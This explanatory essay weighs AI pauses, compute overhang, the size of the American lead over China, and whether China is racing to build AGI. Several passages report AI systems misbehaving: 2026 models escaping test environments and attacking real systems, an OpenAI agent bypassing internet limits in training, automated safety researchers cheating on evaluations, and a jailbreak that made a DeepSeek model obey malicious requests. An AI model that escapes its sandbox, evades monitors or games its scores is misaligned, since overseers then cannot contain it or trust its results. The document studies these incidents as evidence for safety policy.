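- The threat works only if leaders on all sides already believe that superintelligence is dangerous or decisive. One who doubts it may go ahead.
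- To keep up a credible threat, countries may train their best AI systems to fight rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another to stop research that seems harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself, because a government might then accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. On a short timeline, AI could reach that point before the two governments have agreed which projects would provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

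The length of the timeline also affects MAIM because sabotage works best while frontier training depends on a few large data centres that an enemy can find. Better algorithms, better chips and methods of training across many sites will gradually remove that weakness. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, rivals would probably still have clear targets but little time to agree on warnings. Arrival in 2045 would give governments that time, but the targets might have disappeared by then.

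## Whether extra time makes powerful AI safer

Whether extra time lowers the risk from powerful AI depends on how fast developers make AI more capable and how fast researchers and governments learn to control it.

### A frontier that can outrun safety

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, offers a simple model in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). It describes each developer by two levels of capability. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. A developer risks losing control of its AI when its frontier moves beyond its safety range.

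Safety research widens the range of AI capabilities that can be developed safely, testing and forecasting show where that range and the capability frontier are, and restraint holds the frontier back. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Research is a heat lamp that melts the slime, testing is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Restraint helps only if safety research continues in the meantime.

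Faster AI development reduces safety only if safety work doesn't speed up to match. Suppose a company finishes a new generation of models every six months, and researchers need four months to understand each one, so they keep up easily. If development doubles in speed, a generation arrives every three months, and after a year the researchers are four months behind. But if AI also doubles the speed of the research, they need only two months per generation and keep up as easily as before.

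AI probably won't speed up some of the work needed to make powerful AI safer. It can run experiments faster, but legislatures still need hearings and votes, and governments need time to trust each other enough to sign an agreement. This slow work is the best reason to expect extra time to help, because delaying powerful AI by a year gives a legislature a full year to act, however fast AI research moves.

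### How much safety a year has to buy

Delay also postpones the benefits of safe and very advanced AI, which might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 percent. He concludes that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and this risk, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

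Suppose the risk that powerful AI kills everyone starts at 20 percent, and successive years of delay lower it by 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.05 points. Someone who counts only the people alive today should stop waiting after two years, because a third would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation should stop after three. This example illustrates that the best length of delay depends less on the initial risk than on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached the same conclusion in 2026. Considering only people alive today, Bostrom found that delaying for more than a few years was generally not worthwhile, even if the initial risk was as high as 99 percent.

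Carlsmith gives future generations more weight and thinks a few years would easily pass the test, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. He also criticises supporters of a pause who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety, since the other dangers continue in the meantime.

### Whether researchers need the next model

The main objection is that pausing or slowing AI development would also slow safety research, which depends on advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons for this dependence. Researchers need advanced models to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. They also need advanced models to help carry out the research, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both planned to use AI for much of their safety work.

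Nora Belrose made a similar case in a 2023 debate about pausing, recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. She argued that researchers who theorised about AI before there were interesting systems to test had led the field into dead ends. Others replied that some of the early theory had held up. A pause now would leave researchers better placed than either side described, because they would have models far more capable than those of 2023.

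The objection is mainly a reason to time a pause carefully. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to speed up safety research greatly but can't yet overpower humanity. If people will accept only a limited delay, it is most useful during that period. An earlier pause mostly gives more time to human researchers, who are scarce and slow. During a later one, researchers have to work with systems that could escape their control.

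Nobody knows exactly where the best point to pause is, and a developer could pass it without noticing. Carlsmith thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race ahead and pause at the last second, because by then the race will be hard to stop. An earlier pause would also give governments and companies practice at stopping, as the AI Futures Project's proposed trials would.

### How an overhang builds up

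Critics also fear that a pause would replace gradual progress with a sudden jump. A typical pause would stop companies from training larger models, but chipmakers would keep producing faster chips, data centres would keep opening, and researchers would keep looking for training methods that need less computing power. Companies could also keep collecting training data from customers' conversations with existing models. When the pause ended, companies could use everything that had accumulated, known as an overhang, at once.

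Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If both trends continued through a pause, the company could build its next model with far more effective computing power (the power of its chips, adjusted for better methods) than its last one.

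| Length of pause | Growth in computing power | Gain from better methods | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 8 times | 32 times |

The danger of the jump is that it skips the models in between, in which researchers might have found a problem while it was still small. The company still ends up with a model no better than it would have had without a pause. The table probably overstates the effect, because researchers would have fewer large models to test new methods on. It would understate the effect if AI began to find better methods faster than people do.

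The usual reply is that companies don't have to use the whole overhang at once. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) imagined a series of small increases in scale, each followed by another pause until researchers were confident about the next step. Carlsmith also prefers approval at each stage to a single long halt.

Gradually releasing the overhang from a two-year pause could take more than three years. The pause leaves five doublings of effective computing power unused, a 32-fold increase. If regulators then allow one doubling every three months, companies use four doublings a year while the trends in the table add 2.5, so the backlog shrinks by only 1.5 a year. Regulators would have to hold companies back throughout that time, when pressure to catch up would be strongest, while allowing faster progress than before the pause.

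They would also have to judge each step. Within one country, an agency could do this in much the same way that aviation regulators certify aircraft, without building AI itself. Carlsmith argues that an international body would find it harder, because judging a model's safety may require knowing how its developer trained it. The United States would fear that inspectors might pass training methods to China, and any secret Chinese project could then use them.

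A pause could also cover chip production and research into new methods, which would keep the overhang small. Karnofsky wrote that he would choose this kind of worldwide pause if it were up to him. He was unsure about a partial pause on large training runs alone, because it could end in much faster progress and a fiercer race. He was inclined to support a partial pause in the US if it had broad public backing, but not if it rested on executive orders that the next president would probably cancel.

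### How a pause can be wasted

Even a pause without an overhang may achieve nothing. In 2023 many people thought that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large training run, so a six-month ban would hardly have delayed them. Belrose warned that safety researchers might have to ask officials for permission for their experiments, which would slow the work the pause was meant to help. If nothing went wrong during an early pause, the public might decide that the warnings had been false and reject a later pause.

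A pause therefore needs a purpose that fits its length. Security engineers can finish useful work in weeks. Automated researchers can test many ideas in days, though some experiments take much longer. Some people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want to use a pause to make people more intelligent before trying to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this would take more than a decade, and he doubts any government could enforce a pause for that long. The overhang in methods would make enforcement harder each year. At the estimated rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

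### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence on how quickly AI could do safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gave AI agents ten common alignment failures to correct, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests.

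For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to train a much smaller model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the model's score and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

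According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between each model's original score and a perfect score. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test whose scores the agents had not been trying to improve.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after each score and the humans could not. The winning automated score was also the best of about 150, which favours lucky results. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

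The study weakens the claim that safety research has to wait for the next model. Opus 4.8 could still have done this work during a pause on training, at about $4 an hour. But the agents succeeded with failures that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each experiment take much longer. They worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, which is when extra time would help most.

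Good scores in the laboratory may not carry over to real use either. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude agents outperformed a human team on a different alignment problem, but the gains disappeared in production. In a more realistic test by Chen and colleagues, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, close to the released model's 72 percent. The agent had been optimising for the same kind of test, so the result is weak evidence about failures the audit misses.

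Automated researchers also have to be trustworthy. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried. Most involved retesting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none became a winning method. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined AI might be harder to catch.

### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies tried slowing down in the summer of 2026, after their models got out of test environments and attacked real systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, stayed on hold while smaller training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

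According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company spent the two weeks isolating its training systems, tightening network controls and expanding its monitoring. It also strengthened its alignment training and the standards its models had to meet. It then tested the new safeguards on smaller runs before restarting the large one on 28 August. That month OpenAI reported that many other jobs involving Astra, its next flagship model, remained paused until they met the new security standard, and that safety work had priority. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* puts the computing power needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of that used to run the models it covers.

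Anthropic also halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and claims that it is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The pause can explain only part of any improvement. OpenAI also credits changes to the data used in pre-training, the first stage of building a model, which comes before the reinforcement learning that the company interrupted.

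Later that month, despite the new controls, another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run and announced a broader pause on most work in which its most capable models use tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Sloan (2026) quotes him in *Pacing consensus* as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace.

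These pauses show that a company can use a short halt to improve its security and make restarting depend on the improvements, but they are weak evidence about a pause of one or two years. The engineers mostly knew how to isolate a network already, whereas nobody knows how long it will take to align a superhuman system. At the growth rates in the table above, effective computing power grows only about 7 percent in two weeks, so the August pause could not have tested the effects of a large overhang. It also could not show whether a company would keep waiting while rivals overtook it.

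The evidence from past pauses comes mainly from the companies, which decided what to stop, when to resume and what to publish. Outside evaluators could learn more from the next pause by giving the same models the same tests before and after it. They would also need to follow a similar project that didn't pause, because the models might have improved just as much without the pause.

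## How large the American lead is and how much of it rules would cost

OpenAI's two-week pause was too short to show how long the United States could delay without losing its lead. That depends on the size of the lead, measured as the time a rival would need to reach the most advanced developer's present level. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to two years.

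### Measures of the lead

The most dramatic figures measure the American lead in scores rather than in time. Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, which tracked ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model was rated 9.3 percent above the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 percent above it in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the American advantage fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

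Neither result shows how many months China needs to catch up. Arena ratings work much like chess ratings. If they are around 1,300, voters prefer the American model about two times in three when the gap is 9.3 percent, and 53 times in 100 when it is 1.7 percent. The MMLU gap was bound to shrink as both countries' models neared the top of the scale.

The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

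Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, compared with the three months Epoch found in October 2025. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is an indirect measure of China's position, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

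The British and American governments have both tested Chinese models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a wider set of tests.

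In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Arena's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counted seven days between the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and K3, but doubted that the benchmark results settled whether Chinese models had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

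The two government bodies then jointly tested K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, K3 had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another, it had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. These results are preliminary and come from a few tests.

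The American lead looks longest when measured by computing power. Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the United States has ten times as much as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years.

| Who | What they compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models on a general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
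| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models on the same index, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese models and earlier closed models, on hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five subjects | About 8 months |
| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | Kimi K3 and American models | A couple of weeks |
| Astral Codex Ten | Total computing power | 1–2 years |

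### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of the American lead can differ by months depending on the tests used. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI estimated eight. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI settled its list before it saw any results and included private tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's private PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

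The gap also tends to be wider on longer tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on 70 short hacking tasks, but on the long network attack it matched only a model almost seven months old. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly argues that closed models are more robust than open ones with the same scores. If powerful AI has to work for weeks without help, long tasks probably measure the lead better than short ones.

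Even on one index, how far open models lag closed ones depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI gets four months by finding when the best closed model was last not significantly better than today's best open one. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. Dividing the average gap of 8 points by the frontier's rate of progress, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, gives almost seven months.

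The index also covers only models with enough public results, and companies don't always release their best ones, so their internal lead may be longer than the public one. UK AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that by October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on hacking, so the gap wasn't clearly closing.

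Computing power is an input to AI, so a large advantage in chips need not produce an equally large lead in models. If effective computing power grows 5.7-fold a year, the rate in the earlier overhang example, a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about 16 months. Chinese models are less far behind than that, probably because their developers copy American methods and outputs and because American chips are divided among several companies and their customers.

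The most reasonable estimate of the American lead in released models is four to eight months. An estimate of two weeks is too short because it relies mostly on the tests where K3 did best. A lead of a year is possible if companies have much better models in private. All three are shorter than the lead advocates of regulation could once assume. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, an early newsletter post, described the lead as large enough to allow guardrails even if they stifled innovation. With a lead of a few months, the time each rule takes matters much more.

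### What safety rules cost

Alexander estimates that the safety rules under discussion would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. He guesses that METR and a similar nonprofit, Apollo Research, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. A large company would pay higher salaries, so he assumes $25 million for the same testing. He expects OpenAI's next major model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, which makes testing at most a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for future duties, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

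On these figures, American companies could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times as large. An extra 2 percent of computing power is about four days of progress at the growth rate above.

Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that nobody can isolate the cost in this way, because compliance adds coordination, which slows everyone who has to wait for an approval or attend a meeting. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department. He thinks they slow the business by far more than 2.5 percent. He also worries that talented young researchers would avoid companies with more compliance work.

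The Facebook example shows that the direct cost can be misleading, but Krishnan doesn't estimate the indirect cost of the lawyers slowing the company, and he accepts that they may prevent enough harm to be worth it. Alexander's 1 percent already includes a tenfold increase for complexity and delay, though it comes from a few informal conversations. More recent evidence suggests that some safety measures cost much more. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models it covers. The transparency laws don't require such monitoring, but a future law could.

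Krishnan also objects that rules grow. Governments create an office to enforce a sensible rule, and the office then expands, as he thinks happened to financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander uses the same attacks to argue for early rules. He thinks governments overreact after a disaster, so a small rule that prevents one may also prevent a much heavier rule later.

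Illinois went further than California in regulating AI, while New York and Colorado weakened their laws. The risk that rules will expand is a reason to write narrow ones with clear limits. Krishnan himself thinks transparency, whistleblower protection and testing before release can help.

Alexander agrees that some rules could help China. He thinks Colorado's original law, with yearly assessments for schools, hospitals and businesses, could have slowed AI adoption across the economy, the area where he expects China to be strongest. This is the economic version of the race argument, and it has little to do with who trains the best model.

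### Setting the delays against the lead

Some rules would cause delays almost a hundred times longer than others, though proponents of the race argument treat delay as a single danger. The example below uses four kinds of rule.

- A disclosure duty costs four days, which is Alexander's 2 percent converted into time.
- Compulsory testing before release takes 30 days. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model, so a month allows for much more thorough work.
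- A licence takes six months. Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about that long while they completed a security assessment.
- A pause lasts a year.

The table assumes that each delay happens once, stops all progress while it lasts, and doesn't slow China at all.

| Rule | Delay | What remains of a 4-month lead | Of a 7-month lead | Of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
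| Disclosure duty | 4 days | 3.9 months | 6.9 months | 11.9 months |
| Testing before release | 30 days | 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| Licence | 6 months | None; China is 2 months ahead | 1 month | 6 months |
| One-year pause | 12 months | None; China is 8 months ahead | None; China is 5 months ahead | None; the two are level |

The race argument is therefore a serious objection to a one-year pause by the United States alone, which would use up even the longest of the three leads. It is a very weak objection to a disclosure duty, which would use up about 3 percent of the shortest. Disclosure and similar duties would have to raise the cost of training by about 78 percent to use up a four-month lead, roughly 40 times Alexander's estimate. This result would hold even if Krishnan is right that the true cost is several times higher than that estimate.

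The effect of a licence on the lead depends mostly on how fast the regulator works. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks once officials had standardised the documents. American drug regulators used to take a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug and now take about 9.9. A three-week licence would use up less of the lead than the month of testing in the table, while one as slow as today's drug reviews would use up all of a seven-month lead.

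The assumptions lean toward overstating how much each of the four rules would shrink the American lead. Testing before release might not delay the next model at all, because the company can keep using the finished one internally. China's rules also delay Chinese products. A pause might slow China too. Even if it didn't, a one-year pause would leave the two countries roughly level if the AI Futures Project is right that China would need about a year to catch up.

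Repeated delays could shrink the lead further. Suppose a company finishes a new generation of models every six months, and a licensing office adds a month before each training run can begin. If each generation depends on the previous one, the company would lose a four-month lead after four generations, or a little over two years. If the company can prepare the next run while it waits, it loses far less. Regulators can therefore protect most of the lead by letting companies do the paperwork early.

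Some rules could also lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft. If a theft would erase a seven-month lead, a rule that shortens the lead by four days makes up for the loss if it lowers the chance of theft by about two percentage points. Disclosure may not lower the risk that much, since a company can honestly describe weak protection, but requiring stronger protection might.

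### Whether a short timeline protects the leader

Abiri concludes from the shrinking gap that it makes no sense to give up safety for an advantage that lasts only months. This is persuasive if the contest goes on for decades. But if powerful AI arrives in 2028 and being first is decisive, the lead only has to last until then.

A short timeline can help the leader stay ahead, because a rival has less time to close the gap. Suppose the American lead is seven months at the end of 2026 and shrinks by one month a year. It would be five months at the end of 2028 and gone by the end of 2033. Alexander expects China to need ten years to catch up in chip production, so if advanced AI arrives early, the United States will probably also still have more computing power.

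Rules that slow everyday work also do less damage on a short timeline. If compliance slowed every part of a company's research by 5 percent, the company would lose 1.2 months over two years and six months over ten. The growth in rules that Krishnan worries about would also take time, so people who expect AGI in 2040 have more reason to fear a gradual build-up than people who expect it in 2028.

The opposite argument is that each month is worth more near the end of the race. Krishnan sets this out as a decision tree. If AI can improve itself and the race is close, "Every month matters", and rules that meaningfully slow the United States would be a disaster. But even then, a small overhead from rules wouldn't matter.

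Suppose that a Superhuman AI Researcher doubles the speed of its owner's research. If an American company reaches that stage four months before its Chinese rival, it makes eight months of progress at the old pace in those four months. A Chinese company that got there first would gain in the same way. Who arrives first would then matter much more than under steady progress.

A rule should therefore be judged by how likely it is to let China get there first. If the American lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months when the first company is ready, and a rule delays only the American company, the chance that the rule puts China first is the delay divided by 12 months. That is about 1 percent for a four-day delay, 8 percent for 30 days, 50 percent for six months, and 100 percent for a year. A short timeline makes losing first place more harmful, but it hardly makes a four-day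 delay more likely to cause that loss.

Being first to automate AI improvement may not settle the race. A reader commenting on Strange Loop Canon argued that a company with a huge advantage in capability might still be only a few months ahead. If its rivals also automated AI improvement, the company whose systems improved fastest would win, unless the leader could use its early start to stop the others, for example by buying most of the available chips.

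## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Every estimate of how much of its lead the United States can safely give up assumes that China is also racing to build AGI. China clearly wants to be strong in AI, but if its government isn't trying to build AGI first, American restraint is less dangerous than the race argument suggests, and American talk of a race may do harm.

### What would count as racing

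Chinese companies can pursue AGI without their government racing to build it. A company's success would still matter to the United States, because Beijing could take over what the company had built. But a state that had decided to be first could spend more than a company and accept dangers that a company might not.

Four signs would point to such a decision:

- The government concentrates money and chips on a few very large training runs.
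- It keeps the work secret.
- Its leaders name AGI as a goal, at least in internal documents.
- It takes risks to save time, for example by letting developers skip safety reviews.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, showed every sign of a race except an openly stated goal. So if Chinese leaders don't mention AGI in public, that alone does little to show that China isn't racing to build it.

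### The evidence against a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, concluded in a 2025 study that the story of a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". In the same passage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces, he argues that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of this story, and that people in China describe AI competition differently. He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States, and that many people who promote the story of a race with China gain from it through investment or looser rules.

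He later co-wrote the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which describes how the technology industry used China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is good evidence about American motives but much weaker evidence about Chinese ones.

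Chinese state spending looks small for a race. According to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025), by mid-2024 the government had put $6.1 billion directly into eight national computing clusters, which had attracted another $28 billion. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the policy analyst Kyle Chan cited a Reuters report that America's largest technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI that year. The Chinese clusters' combined funding, raised over several years, is about 5 percent of that. The comparison is rough because it leaves out other Chinese programmes, such as a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment that the state-owned Bank of China has announced.

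The government's stated goals are also different. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) describes a strategy built around long-term economic development, whose main programme, the AI+ Initiative, promotes the use of AI across the economy. In 2024 the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that matched Western ones. According to The Wire China, the government then put more effort into adoption, with no sign of a Manhattan-type project, though this would have been a natural moment to start one. Chan similarly thinks Chinese policymakers are running several AI races at once, including one to make models more efficient.

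Chinese companies have also released many of their best models for anyone to download, rather than keeping them secret. But a company short of chips has its own reasons to do this, since users who run a model on their own computers don't need the developer's. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American restrictions made computing power more expensive and harder to obtain in China. Companies' open releases also don't show what a secret state laboratory might be doing.

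China's regulators have sometimes chosen caution over speed, as when they delayed Baidu's chatbot. A government that put speed first would be unlikely to do this, but the delay affected a product and didn't stop Baidu from training its next model.

Arbel and Tokson object for a different reason, arguing that an AI race has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but AI knowledge leaks through published papers, departing staff and copied outputs, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. They accept that some technologies don't leak this way. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades because they depend on manufacturing skill and enormous investment. They also accept that AI able to improve itself might create a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity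 to let rivals catch up.

If they are right, a race would be pointless, but China could still be running one. Arbel and Tokson also want the United States to return to ordinary cost-benefit regulation, so they have a stake in the answer. Graylin has one too. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he questions whether a decisive race to AGI exists and discloses that he spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

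### The evidence for a race

Some Chinese companies openly pursue AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI the company's goal. Such statements also help attract investors and talented staff, as they do in California.

Recorded Future (2025) judges that the US and Chinese governments almost certainly see leading the race to AGI as critical to national security. The company sells intelligence about security threats, so it has a commercial reason to take them seriously. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* describes China as pursuing "AGI supremacy" and cites state incentives and investment in AI companies. But many governments subsidise industries they consider important, so subsidies alone don't show that a government wants to build AGI first.

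Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and its *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models, which leaves American models 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States has done neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by putting them to use faster in its economy and armed forces.

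Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario and uses both mainly to argue for policies it supports. It also competes with the Chinese companies it describes, and the restrictions it recommends would hold them back. Its claim that China is "highly motivated" to become the leading AI power is plausible, but the evidence it gives fits several motives. For example, China started its main chip programmes years before the United States restricted exports, so they can't have been a response to those restrictions, but few governments were thinking about AGI at the time.

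The company's figures may even be a reason for China not to race. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. A government that expects to lose a competition over the largest training runs may sensibly concentrate on applications. If so, China emphasizes adoption because it is short of chips, and its leaders might choose differently if the shortage ended.

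Copying is the strongest evidence that Chinese companies are determined to keep up. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers in more than 16 million exchanges. They also note that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. However, copying lets a company follow a leader cheaply but is a poor way to overtake one. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies copy to avoid investing in their own training data, which is an ordinary commercial motive.

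China also shows some signs of secrecy and risk-taking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Anthropic says that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models private, and that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Weak safeguards make Chinese models more dangerous, but small budgets could explain them just as well as haste.

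As of 2026, the evidence suggests that several Chinese companies want to build AGI and that their government wants the benefits of AI, but not that Beijing has started a crash programme to build AGI first. Companies that already have the staff and the ambition would make it easier for the government to start one later.

### How talk of a race can start one

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one country's defensive measures look like a threat to another. The United States might expand its AI programme because it fears China. Chinese officials, unsure of the motive, might see a rival preparing to dominate them and expand their own programme. American officials could then cite that expansion as proof that their fear was justified. Arbel and Tokson think believing in an AI race could create one in this way.

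Chinese officials can cite many American statements, from the AI Action Plan's title to the proposal for a new Manhattan Project. They can also point to American chip restrictions, which are more concrete. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus in China that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. They add that the United States has been inconsistent too, because it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China.

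American conduct can't fully explain China's ambitions in AI. Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and Chinese leaders have called the technology strategically important ever since. The United States probably has less influence over whether China has an ambitious AI policy than over whether that policy becomes a race for AGI. Its influence over a race also matters most to the earlier calculation, in which the case for restraint depended largely on how likely China was to race in response.

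### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI directly. Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, their trade negotiators held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the leaders announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

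The White House's official text on the agreement refers to "super intelligence" throughout, while China's refers to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new term. Trump uses it for AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about systems far beyond human ability. His UN promise to "only encourage superintelligence" may also have been about ordinary AI.

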